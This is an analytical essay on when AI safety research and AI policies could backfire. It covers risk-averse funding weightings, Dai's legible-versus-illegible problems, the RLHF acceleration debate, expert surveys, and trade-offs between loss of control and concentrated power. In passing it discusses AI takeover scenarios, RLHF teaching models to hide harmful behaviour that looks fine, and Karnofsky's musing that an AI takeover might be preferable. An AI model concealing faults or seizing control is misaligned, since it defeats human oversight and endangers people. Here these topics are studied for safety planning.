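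Rethink Priorities did not claim that the link exists. It might exist because rapid technological progress could lead both to fast settlement and to a fierce race between AI companies, in which safety research is more likely to speed up dangerous systems. But rapid progress might also make good alignment research spread faster, which would produce the first row. A funder who relies on the far future for most of a project's value needs an estimate of q for the futures that matter most, rather than an average over all futures.

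### Risk-averse weightings

A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving ten for certain, but many people would prefer the certainty. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Duffy tested several ways to represent such preferences. She applied them to generic existential risk projects, not to the AI project in the tool. Her "risky" project has a higher expected value than her "conservative" one, but is less likely to have an effect and more likely to backfire if it does.

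The table gives her results for projects whose effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. The numbers are orders of magnitude, so 5 means at least 100,000 units of value per $1,000, and −5 means a loss of at least that size. Units differ between rows, so the signs are more informative than the sizes.

| Weighting | Risky project | Conservative project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 4 |
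| Averse to poor results from one's own money, by rank | −5 | −3 |
| Averse to poor results from one's own money, by size | −5 | −2 |
| Averse to pessimistic estimates of one's effect on risk, mildly | 3 | 4 |
| The same, strongly | −5 | 4 |
| Averse to bad states of the world | 4 | 3 |
| The same, plus strong aversion to uncertain probabilities | −4 | 3 |

The risky project is worse than doing nothing under four of the six risk-averse weightings, and the conservative project is worse than doing nothing under two. Duffy describes many of her inputs as guesses, so these results depend on those guesses.

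The weighting by rank, adapted from a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, orders the possible results of a donation from worst to best and gives the worst ones extra weight. At Duffy's moderate setting, a donor will give up saving ten people for certain to try to save 1,000 only if the attempt has at least a 5% chance of success. The donor therefore treats a 5% chance as if it were 1%. If the weighting works by raising probabilities to a power, the power is about 1.54.

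For the default AI project, this weighting treats the 1.89% chance of benefit as 0.22% and the 0.81% chance of harm as 1.24%. This lowers the project's value from 0.016 to about −0.0015, even though the harm would be less than a third as large as the benefit. Duffy's version penalizes the project more because it counts as benefits only the catastrophes that the project actually prevents, which are much rarer than reductions in risk.

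The weighting by size comes from Bottomley and Williamson. As benefits grow, their weight falls towards zero, and as harms grow, their weight rises towards 2. The default AI project's value turns negative once a harm carries about 7.8 times the weight of a benefit (0.70 divided by 0.09). Because extinction involves such large numbers, even mild aversion of this kind can push the ratio past that point.

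The mild and strong versions in the middle of the table value changes in risk, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Duffy generated many estimates of how much each project would change the risk, then gave the worst estimates extra weight. The risky project has some very bad estimates because it may well backfire, while the conservative project has few. (Using a range of probabilities without weighting them is a different approach, which Anthony DiGiovanni applies to AI risk work.)

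Aversion to bad states of the world has the opposite effect, because human extinction is one of those states. A donor who gives extinction extra weight has more reason to fund work that will probably prevent it. The risky project has negative value for her only if she is also strongly averse to uncertain probabilities.

The results in Duffy's companion report also depended largely on the chance of backfire. If donors were slightly averse to poor results from their own money, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring became worse than doing nothing, while projects with a 10% chance generally remained better than doing nothing.

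### Should funders be averse to risk in their own impact?

One argument for this kind of aversion is that donors want to help someone, and a donor who backs projects that are unlikely to succeed may give all her life without helping anyone. Duffy also mentions doubts about the probabilities. A funder may estimate that a project has a 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,800, which gives an expected gain of 18 lives. If the chance of killing 1,800 people were really 2%, the expected gain would be zero.

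The case against risk aversion about the results of one's own money starts from the people who need help. Suppose a funder can pay either for treatment that is certain to save ten patients or for a flood barrier that has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people. The barrier saves 20 lives on average. At Duffy's moderate setting, a funder with this aversion chooses the treatment. A funder who wants to avoid the worst states of the world has reason to build the barrier, because it helps in those states.

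Now suppose that 1,000 funders in different towns face the same choice, and that the floods are independent. If they all pay for treatment, they save 10,000 people. If they all build barriers, they save 20,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 200 chance of saving fewer than 10,000. At the moderate setting, every funder refuses to build because she might make no difference, and almost certainly thousands more people die than if they had all built barriers.

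AI projects average out less well because they all try to prevent the same catastrophe. Even so, a funder's wish to be the one who made the difference seems a weak reason to leave that catastrophe more likely. It is also unclear how strong this wish is in practice. Duffy based the moderate setting on her own intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted odds above 5%.

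Aversion to causing harm is easier to defend. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and the people a project endangers have usually not agreed to the risk. A funder can act on this by giving extra weight to harms without penalising projects that fail without doing harm. If she is instead worried that an analyst has overestimated the benefits, she should correct the estimate.

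### The 2026 version

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a successor to the model, together with a fund that divides donations between causes according to its results. One of the successor's settings, "Downside Critical", gives harms this kind of extra weight. It multiplies every outcome below zero by 5, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*. The 2023 AI project would still have a positive expected value under this setting, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25. But if harms are as large as benefits before the multiplication, the result is 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.80. Whether the project is worth funding then depends on whether harms are assumed to be 0.3 times as large as benefits or equally large, a choice with little evidence behind it.

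A different setting, "Upside Skeptical", gives less weight to the most optimistic simulations. Results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. The weight then drops to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows the effect on four funds, for a donor who values only humans and gives some weight to the far future.

| Fund | Expected value | Upside Skeptical |
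|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The 2023 project shows why the signs change. Its benefits make up the top 1.89% of outcomes, all within the range where the weight is falling. Together they count as much as a 0.05% chance of benefit would at full weight. The 0.81% chance of harm is at the bottom of the distribution and keeps its full weight. The project's value is about −0.002, and it would be positive only if the loss ratio were below 0.06. A rule meant to guard against exaggerated benefits therefore lowers the value of any project whose benefits are rare, even if they are well supported, and does not correct for exaggerated harms.

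A rough estimate from the published scores also puts the AI fund's expected harms at 96% or more of its expected benefits, compared with 13% in the 2023 defaults. The sceptical weighting leaves harms in place, so the expected harms must be at least about 2.7 × 10³¹, and the expected benefits exceed them by only 1.1 × 10³⁰. If harms and benefits are equally large on average, 96% corresponds to odds of about 51/49, the same as Karnofsky's.

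Such a small difference between two large numbers is hard to estimate by simulation. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the current model runs between thousands and millions of simulations for each fund, whereas the 2023 model needed billions. Unless the current model uses a more efficient method, the AI fund's expected value could be positive partly by chance.

The model assumes that each extra dollar to a fund does less good than the last, but Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it also fails to distinguish between projects that become less likely to work and projects that become more likely to backfire. Suppose that extra money for the 2023 AI project is worth half as much as the first grant. If this is because the chance of any effect has halved, the extra money is still worth giving under Downside Critical. If instead the chance of backfire has risen from 30% to 53%, the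 expected value is the same, but the extra money does harm under Downside Critical.

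## Alignment research whose success brings deployment forward

Some alignment research might do harm because it works, a possibility missing from Rethink Priorities' model, in which a project either works or backfires. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed until researchers appear to have solved such a problem. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead without a solution. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe.

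One of his examples of a visible problem is an AI system that helps terrorists build bioweapons on request. He was reluctant to give examples of hidden problems because he expected most readers to dismiss them, but he listed some in a follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. These include AI systems that are too bad at philosophy to avoid catastrophic errors, a likely advantage for attackers over defenders, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

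### A benefit and a harm with the same cause

Suppose a project lowers the risk of catastrophe from a visible problem by 5 percentage points, and AI companies then deploy sooner. The lost time has a 70% chance of adding 1 point of risk from hidden problems and a 30% chance of adding 12. The project therefore has a 70% chance of lowering the total risk by 4 points and a 30% chance of raising it by 7, so on average it removes 0.7 points. The loss ratio is 1.75, so the project would break even if the chance of harm were about 36%.

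The table shows what happens if the project grows or shrinks and its benefit and harm change in proportion. All figures are percentage points of risk.

| Size of project | Risk removed if it helps | Risk added if it harms | Average removed, 30% chance of harm | Average removed, 40% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 3.5 | 0.35 | −0.2 |
| Original | 4 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Double | 8 | 14 | 1.4 | −0.8 |

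More money or better researchers cannot make a project in the last column worth funding. A model that treats harm as random error would not show this, because in such a model evidence that the research will succeed always raises the project's estimated value. Suppose that the research has a 50% chance of failing, and that a failure changes nothing. If a success has a 40% chance of doing harm, the project is worth −0.2 points. If the funder then learns that the research is certain to succeed, the value falls to −0.4. She has to study what companies would do with a success to find out whether the project is worth funding.

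Extra alignment work may also increase the benefit and the harm at different rates. If companies wait to deploy until researchers have solved every visible problem, extra work on one problem brings deployment forward only if that problem would otherwise be the last one solved.

### Whether visible problems delay deployment

Several commenters on Dai's post doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that alignment problems were already visible and unsolved, yet the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if they saw a 20% chance of catastrophe.

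A third commenter discussed the case that had prompted the post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to work on alignment at Anthropic. The commenter assumed that Carlsmith would help write the company's model spec, a document describing how its AI should behave, and argued that without him the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. In reply to a similar objection, Dai said that his argument still applies to any safety problems that do hold up deployment.

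This reply saves the argument but narrows it, and it also affects the benefit. If companies would have waited for a solution, nobody would have faced the visible risk, so solving the problem only brings the date forward. With the figures above, that adds 4.3 points of hidden risk on average. If companies would have deployed anyway, the date stays the same and the research removes 5 points of visible risk. A funder who is unsure which of these is true should expect net harm if she thinks the chance that companies would have waited is above 54%. (The first model counts both effects in full. It suits research that makes AI more useful as well as safer, so that even companies that would never have waited move faster.)

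Dai's recommendation depends on the same assumption. He thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, which is true only if leaders delay deployment once they see the problem. He also warns that a project can go from helpful to harmful partway through. Researchers working on a hidden problem may make it visible, and from then on their progress towards solving it may hasten deployment while other problems remain hidden. He advises them to be ready to move to something else.

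The commenter who discussed Carlsmith's work objected that this could mean abandoning a problem just when it becomes easiest to solve. Researchers can test solutions to a visible problem on real models, but they may have no way to check their ideas about a hidden one. Dai's comparison assumed that the two were equally tractable. If an hour of work achieves ten times as much on the visible problem, that problem may still be the better choice, but only if the work does good on balance, since greater tractability would otherwise increase the harm.

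### False security

Research that doesn't solve even the visible problem can also bring deployment forward, if it gives developers the false sense of security that Karnofsky worried about. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin added that a group of people might use better control over AI to seize power. Karnofsky agreed, and said developers who felt more confident of controlling their systems might be more willing to press ahead.

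The model shows how little false confidence it takes to make a project harmful. Suppose there is a chance f that the technique only appears to work. The 5-point benefit then disappears, but companies still deploy sooner. The average reduction in risk is

5(1 − f) − 4.3,

which is zero when f is 14%. In ordinary research, a 14% chance of failure costs 14% of the expected benefit. Here it wipes out the whole gain, because nobody notices the failure in time to change the deployment date. The true threshold is probably lower, since the calculation leaves out any increase in the visible risk from deploying early.

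### The dispute over human feedback

People in AI safety had argued over a real case of this kind before Dai wrote his post. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that would get high ratings. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Christiano (2023) defended the work two months later in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

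Christiano argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had put basic solutions into practice. Several more ambitious proposals use the same techniques as RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He also thought RLHF's effect on AI progress had been small, because developers could get similar results by other means. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

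A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought this estimate was far too low. The critic argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and put ChatGPT's effect on AI capabilities at about $10 billion of extra investment. The critic credited RLHF with most of that effect because it was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The reply was that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, released when the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

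The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. The reply accepted an increase of that size and estimated that it would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or less if the increase lasted only a year. It put the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI spending, which would raise the estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten.

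The harm depends on what people would have done with the lost time. Suppose each extra year of preparation removes 10 points of hidden risk, which is a high figure. Losing three days adds less than 0.1 points, losing four weeks adds about 0.8, and losing ten weeks adds about 1.9. To add 12 points, as in the model's unlucky outcome, the research would have to bring deployment forward by more than 14 months. The critic did allow for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and as with other rare disasters, this could account for most of the expected harm.

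Christiano also thought the lost time mattered little because he expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so a week lost in 2020 matters less than a week lost later. He further argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly. He thinks these effects cancel most of what a delay would have gained.

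Another commenter argued that either other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and his work made no difference, or they would not have, and he was responsible for the acceleration. He replied that doing something sooner still matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This seems right. If there is a 90% chance that someone else would have produced the same research at the same time, the project's expected benefit and expected harm both fall to a tenth of what they were, so its expected value keeps the same sign. A researcher therefore cannot use "someone else would have done it" to excuse the acceleration while claiming full credit for the safety.

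RLHF may also make hidden problems worse without changing when models are deployed. A commenter on Dai's post considered this more worrying than false confidence. Training a model on human ratings teaches it to avoid behaviour that looks bad, but leaves harmful behaviour that looks fine. Christiano had answered a version of this objection in 2023, arguing that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study their faults, and that developers without RLHF would have covered up the same faults with cruder methods. He thought his critics were too optimistic that superficial problems would force companies to look for deep solutions.

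The dispute concerns a single technique, but *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a more general question for any safety project: how does it improve safety more than general capabilities? In a related 2024 study, *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues scored dozens of language models for general capability using standard tests, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results rose closely in line with capability. A higher score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a project has made AI safer at a given level of capability, and a funder who relies on it could overestimate the 5-point benefit in the model. However, the correlation does not show that safety research speeds up AI, because more capable models may simply do better on both kinds of test.

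### Safety measures that make the next failure worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), present a broader argument against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because a fall from four feet will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her.

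The argument that people should not make AI safer has four premises. The first is that AI will at some point cause a serious failure, for example one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people should not do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects its conclusion to say which premise is false.

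The obvious candidate is the certainty of failure. Suppose instead that a safety measure has a probability p of preventing failure for good, and otherwise postpones it until it does m times as much damage. The measure reduces expected damage if

p > 1 − 1/m.

The measure needs more than a 50% chance of preventing a later failure altogether if that failure would be twice as bad, and more than a 90% chance if it would be ten times as bad. The argument can therefore hold even if its first premise is quite doubtful.

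Cappelen and colleagues also give reasons to expect p to be low. Safety depends on fallible people, such as regulators and programmers. Preventing every disaster takes near-perfect precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if AI also strengthens safeguards, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment is enough for a disaster. In a separate reply to critics of a related paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend further doubts about alignment, including the worry that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. These are reasons to think that safety is difficult, but they do not establish that failure is close to certain, and with m at 2 the conclusion holds only if p is below 50%.

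The value of m is also open to dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater capability may strengthen safeguards, so whether it makes AI more dangerous depends on how people develop and use it. Cappelen and colleagues claim only that a more powerful system's failure will be worse on average. They acknowledge that if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be, the argument stops applying once AI is powerful enough to reach that limit.

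A more serious weakness is that the argument counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but lowers total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that one should save the village in this case, but reply that in reality the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself.

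Losing the village would save lives overall if the warning lowered the chance of each later attack by as little as half a percentage point. But this requires people to learn from small disasters, and elsewhere in the paper Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can learn from AI failures fast enough to keep up. If those doubts are justified, a small early disaster does harm without preventing a larger one.

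The third premise fails for some safety measures. A commenter on LessWrong who had skimmed *AI Safety* objected that the main measure people are arguing for is a pause or halt in AI development. A halt stops the climb, so it does not lead to a fall from higher up. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary efforts to limit damage, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, as long as these do not encourage faster development. They also accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since the climber could grab them while falling. Their argument is strongest against measures that mainly let companies build more powerful systems, so it applies to much the same measures as Dai's.

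### Choosing what to study and publish

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has defended technical research by comparing it with not thinking about a problem until it arises. He imagines two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a new board game. One studies the rules while the other watches television. The first team may come up with bad ideas, but he would still bet on it, because its planning only has to be better than none.

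This is a good answer to the objection that researchers know too little to help. It is less convincing against Dai, because studying the rules of a board game doesn't make the game start sooner. If alignment research brings deployment forward, researchers may have a better plan but less time to carry it out.

Byrnes also argued that researchers can deal with such harms case by case. Some publications would help on certain plausible views and do no harm on any of them. When a publication would do harm on some views, researchers can often remove the harm by changing what they publish. He thought most technical safety research was already harmless in this sense, though he suspected this was less true of governance work. His opponent in the debate thought almost all technical research involved real trade-offs. Neither had counted, so a funder can't get a figure for q from their disagreement.

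It does suggest how she might improve a project. Suppose the researchers in the first model leave out the results that would be most useful for building products. This halves the hidden risk but loses a fifth of the benefit, because some companies that need the safety technique can no longer copy it in full. The project then has a 70% chance of lowering the total risk by 3.5 points and a 30% chance of raising it by 2. The average reduction in risk rises from 0.7 to 1.85 points, and the break-even chance of harm rises from 36% to 64%. Doubling the original project's budget instead would have raised the average to 1.4 points and left the break-even chance at 36%.

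## AI policies that lower one risk and raise another

Alignment research that speeds up deployment adds to the danger it was meant to reduce. An AI policy can also lower one risk and raise a different one. For example, some people who fear losing control of AI want only a few organisations to develop the most advanced systems. Helen Toner, the interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, explained their reasoning in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Racing may lead developers to take risks, and two leading developers can coordinate to avoid this more easily than ten can. An outside body can also regulate a few companies more easily than many.

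Toner sees the logic but asks, "Then what?" If the policy works, a very small group controls an extremely powerful technology, and she thinks small groups with great power have usually been bad for the rest of humanity. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, warns that surveillance, persuasion and control technologies could let such a group entrench its rule. Karnofsky, in remarks collected in *Quotes*, has a similar worry about governance work in general. He says most policies make power either more or less centralised, and therefore have a high chance of doing harm. He thinks even giving a future government more options carries this risk, because nobody knows who will be in office.

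Wiblin, who interviewed Toner, said that the choice of policy depends heavily on the relative size of the two risks. But equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and they still disagree after discussing it.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a policy cuts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by a tenth, but adds one percentage point of risk that a small group takes lasting power. Assume for now that the two catastrophes are equally bad. If p is the original chance of losing control, in percent, the policy lowers the total risk by

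0.1p − 1

percentage points.

| Chance of losing control | Loss-of-control risk removed | Concentrated-power risk added | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |

The policy breaks even at 10%, so two people can agree about everything it would do and still disagree about whether it helps. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool without goals of its own will be near the bottom of the table but, as Toner points out, can still worry about who controls the tool.

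People may also disagree about how much the policy would achieve. Toner doubts that governments can keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands for long, because the computing power needed to match a given AI system falls quickly after someone first builds it. Her concern was people using AI to make weapons or hack computers, but a similar doubt could apply here. If the policy has only a 50% chance of keeping the number of developers small, and adds its point of risk whether or not it succeeds, the break-even estimate rises from 10% to 20%.

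### Why counting objectors misleads

Suppose a funder gives equal weight to the 50% and 0.1% estimates. She then thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy does harm. But the policy removes 4 points of risk if the first estimate is right and adds 0.99 if the second is, so on average it removes about 1.5 points. Because the loss ratio r is only about 0.25, she would have to put more than 80% of the weight on the lower estimate before the policy did harm on average.

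If she only counted objectors and assumed that harms and benefits were equally large, she would value the policy at zero. The next table shows how misleading this method can be for panels of ten equally credible experts.

| Experts' estimates of losing control | Experts who expect net harm | Discount factor if r = 1 | Average risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five say 50%, five say 0.1% | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
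| Two say 50%, eight say 0.1% | 8 | −0.6 | 0.01 |
| Eight say 12%, two say 0.1% | 2 | 0.6 | −0.04 |

In the second panel, the policy's expected benefits and harms are roughly equal, although eight of the ten experts object to it. In the third panel, eight experts support it, but each expects it to reduce risk by only 0.2 points, while the two objectors expect it to add almost a full point.

The funder wrongly gets zero because she combines a q of 50% from one method with an r of 1 from another. In the first method, q is the chance that the policy raises the total risk, and the matching loss ratio r is 0.25. The second method considers only the futures in which the policy changes whether there is a catastrophe. On average, the policy prevents a catastrophe in 2.5% of all futures and causes one in 1%, so q is about 29%. Every catastrophe counts equally, so r is 1. Both methods give an average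 reduction of 1.5 points.

### What experts have said about harm

For its 2023 *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it had reason to believe knew about the subject, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, which were more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a single project. *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a Hear This Idea interview with one of the survey's organisers, gives better monitoring of large computing clusters worldwide as an example of roughly this kind of goal. Rethink Priorities keeps the results in a separate folder and asks readers to follow a policy on sharing them.

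Respondents to such a survey might rate a goal negatively because they think the money would do more good elsewhere, even if they do not expect harm. If 30 of the 107 respondents had called a goal harmful, the share among all 229 people contacted could have been anywhere from 13% to 66%, because 122 did not reply. The survey took place in October and November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT made AI a major topic in Congress.

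In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported broad agreement among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, who rated 50 practices that companies trying to build human-level AI might adopt. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports that 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. A majority supported every practice but one. However, an expert can want companies to accept audits and still oppose a law that requires them. Toner lists strict rules that keep new competitors out as one way well-meant regulation could concentrate power.

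For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk most, and also, "Could this backfire in some way?" He often phrased the second question in terms of speeding up AI. Interviewees commonly objected that any useful safety research could do that, and that the alternative was to do none.

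The most popular choice was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how a neural network works, which got six votes in favour and two against. These votes do not give a reliable estimate of q, whether a funder divides the two votes against by the eight votes cast (25%) or by all 17 interviewees (12%). A vote against may mean only that the interviewee thinks the field is overrated, and McLean warns that interviewees who did not mention a view may still hold it.

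Three interviewees wanted to slow AI development and one was explicitly against it, but three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake and only one was in favour. One of the campaign's critics, the AI researcher Nora Belrose, had argued that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on weaker models, make a sudden jump in AI more likely when it ended, and push development to places with looser rules. Ben Cottier, who wanted to buy time, conceded that regulation could slow careful countries and let a reckless one develop powerful AI first.

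One interviewee, Adam Gleave, said the AI safety field had "quite possibly" been harmful for the world, and five thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which safety concerns helped to create, was probably bad. Ryan Greenblatt made the milder criticism that most of what people were doing was about three times worse than what they would do if they understood the situation better. A project that achieves a third of its potential still does good, so his criticism should lower G, the benefit of a helpful project, but not q.

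These surveys are old for such a fast-moving field, and none of them measures q for a particular policy. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) offers no newer count of expert opinion, but it argues that where experts disagree, it becomes more important to assess their specific arguments. For the policy above, that means asking each expert for three estimates that a vote for or against it would not reveal: how likely loss of control is, how much the policy would reduce that likelihood, and how much risk of concentrated power it would add.

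### Combining the estimates

The funder then has to combine the answers. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* treats wide disagreement among AI experts as reason enough to distrust any one expert's forecast. But the funder can average the forecasts in different ways, and the choice of method can change whether a project's expected value comes out positive or negative.

She could average the experts' probabilities and calculate the policy's value from the result, or calculate its value for each expert and average those values. In the example, both methods give 1.5 points, because the benefit is always a tenth of the risk. They give different answers if people who think the risk is high also expect the policy to reduce it by a smaller fraction. Wiblin says that those who think loss of control is overwhelmingly likely also think the technical problems are overwhelmingly hard. Suppose the expert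 who says 50% expects the policy to cut the risk by only a fiftieth, while the expert who says 0.1% still expects it to cut the risk by a tenth.

| Method | Calculation | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average the inputs first | 6% of 25.05, minus 1 | 0.5 |
| Average the experts' values | (0 − 0.99) / 2 | −0.5 |

The second method is right because it keeps each expert's estimates together. The first treats the risk as both fairly high and fairly easy to reduce, which neither expert believes.

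Forecasters can average probabilities in different ways. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%. They might instead take the geometric mean of the odds, multiplying odds of 1 to 1 by odds of 1 to 999 and taking the square root. This gives a probability of about 3%, at which the original policy adds 0.7 percentage points of risk.

The ordinary average makes sense if the funder thinks one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are judging the same evidence and each is wrong by some factor, so that the truth probably lies between them. The ordinary average seems to fit this dispute better, because the two sides disagree about what AI is. But it gives the highest estimate a lot of influence. If the expert who said 50% had exaggerated and really believed 15%, the policy would add about a quarter of a percentage point of risk on average.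 So the funder needs a reason to take the high estimate seriously besides a well-informed person holding it.

### Shared blind spots

Averaging expert opinions helps only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 17 opinions is about as accurate as averaging 1.9 independent ones. Averaging 107 raises that figure only to 2.0, which is the limit however many experts are added. A funder who wants a more accurate estimate should therefore prioritize finding people who think differently over finding more people.

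Some evidence suggests that AI safety experts share mistakes. Ole Jorgensen told McLean that many people were probably deferring to others without realising it. All of McLean's interviewees at least partly accepted that AI was an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. Toner worries about groupthink among people who, like her, came to the subject through the same social circles. She values working at CSET with people who mostly came to it in other ways.

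According to Wiblin, people in the 2000s generally expected an AI system to improve itself very quickly, perhaps without much computing power. In that case, power would become concentrated whatever anyone did. A policy that limited AI to a few developers would then add no risk of concentrated power, and the last term in 0.1p − 1 would disappear. Everyone who made this assumption would approve of the policy, whether they put the chance of losing control at 50% or 0.1%. Surveying them would therefore reveal no objections, even though the policy would do harm at any p below 10% if the assumption were wrong.

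The funder also can't count on new evidence to settle the matter soon. CSET held a workshop on automating AI research, and Toner said it was surprisingly hard to get people with different views to make different predictions about the years before such automation. If progress speeds up, people who expect limits say AI will reach those limits sooner. If AI agents struggle to click on the right part of a screen, people who expect rapid progress may say that fixing this will bring an even bigger speedup. Each view is consistent, so events that look like evidence to one side may not persuade the other.

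### Disagreements about value

The calculation so far assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad, but people disagree about this too. Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of extreme, locked-in inequality at around 5%. She thought such inequality might be a "fate worse than death" for the world, and she supports open-source AI partly because it spreads power more widely. With her estimates, the policy would add 0.9 percentage points of risk overall, even if the two outcomes were equally bad. If inequality is worse, the policy would do harm even if it removed the whole risk of takeover.

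In *Quotes*, Karnofsky wonders whether AI systems that took over might be better than humans, in which case preventing a takeover could be a mistake.

Let v be how bad lasting rule by a small group is, compared with losing control of AI. The policy's value is then 0.1p − v. Suppose two people agree that p is 20%, but one sets v at 1 and the other sets it at 3. The first expects the policy to gain one point, and the second expects it to lose one. Better forecasts of AI would not narrow their disagreement. If the funder records it as a 50% chance of harm, she may commission research into loss of control when she needs to decide how to weigh the two outcomes.

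Averaging their values is also harder than averaging their forecasts, because the result can depend on the unit used. Suppose the funder is unsure whether rule by a small group is a fifth as bad as losing control or five times as bad. If the 50% and 0.1% estimates get equal weight, the policy lowers the risk of losing control by 2.5 percentage points and raises the risk of concentrated power by 1 point.

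| Unit | Average badness of the other outcome | Policy's average value |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control = 1 | 2.6 | 2.5 − 2.6 = −0.1 |
| Rule by a small group = 1 | 2.6 | 2.5 × 2.6 − 1 = 5.5 |

The policy looks slightly harmful in one unit and very good in the other, although the facts and the two moral views are the same in both. If the unit is the badness of one outcome, either losing control or rule by a small group, the average gives more influence to the person who thinks the other outcome is five times worse. The funder has to choose a common scale before an average means anything, and she can't get that scale from a survey of AI experts.

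### Reducing the trade-off

Wiblin suggested looking for policies that reduce both risks, or reduce one without raising the other. Toner recommended making companies disclose more about their systems, hiring more technical experts in government, and funding basic research into how AI works. She also favoured defences against cyber and biological attacks, and research on using AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

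Policies that nobody considers harmful may reduce risk less, however. Suppose a disclosure rule cuts the chance of losing control by a fiftieth and adds no other risk. It removes 1 percentage point of risk if p is 50% and 0.002 points if p is 0.1%, so neither expert objects. With equal weight on the two estimates, it removes 0.5 points on average, a third of what the concentrating policy removes. The disclosure rule is the better choice only if the funder puts less than about a quarter of the weight on the 50% estimate.

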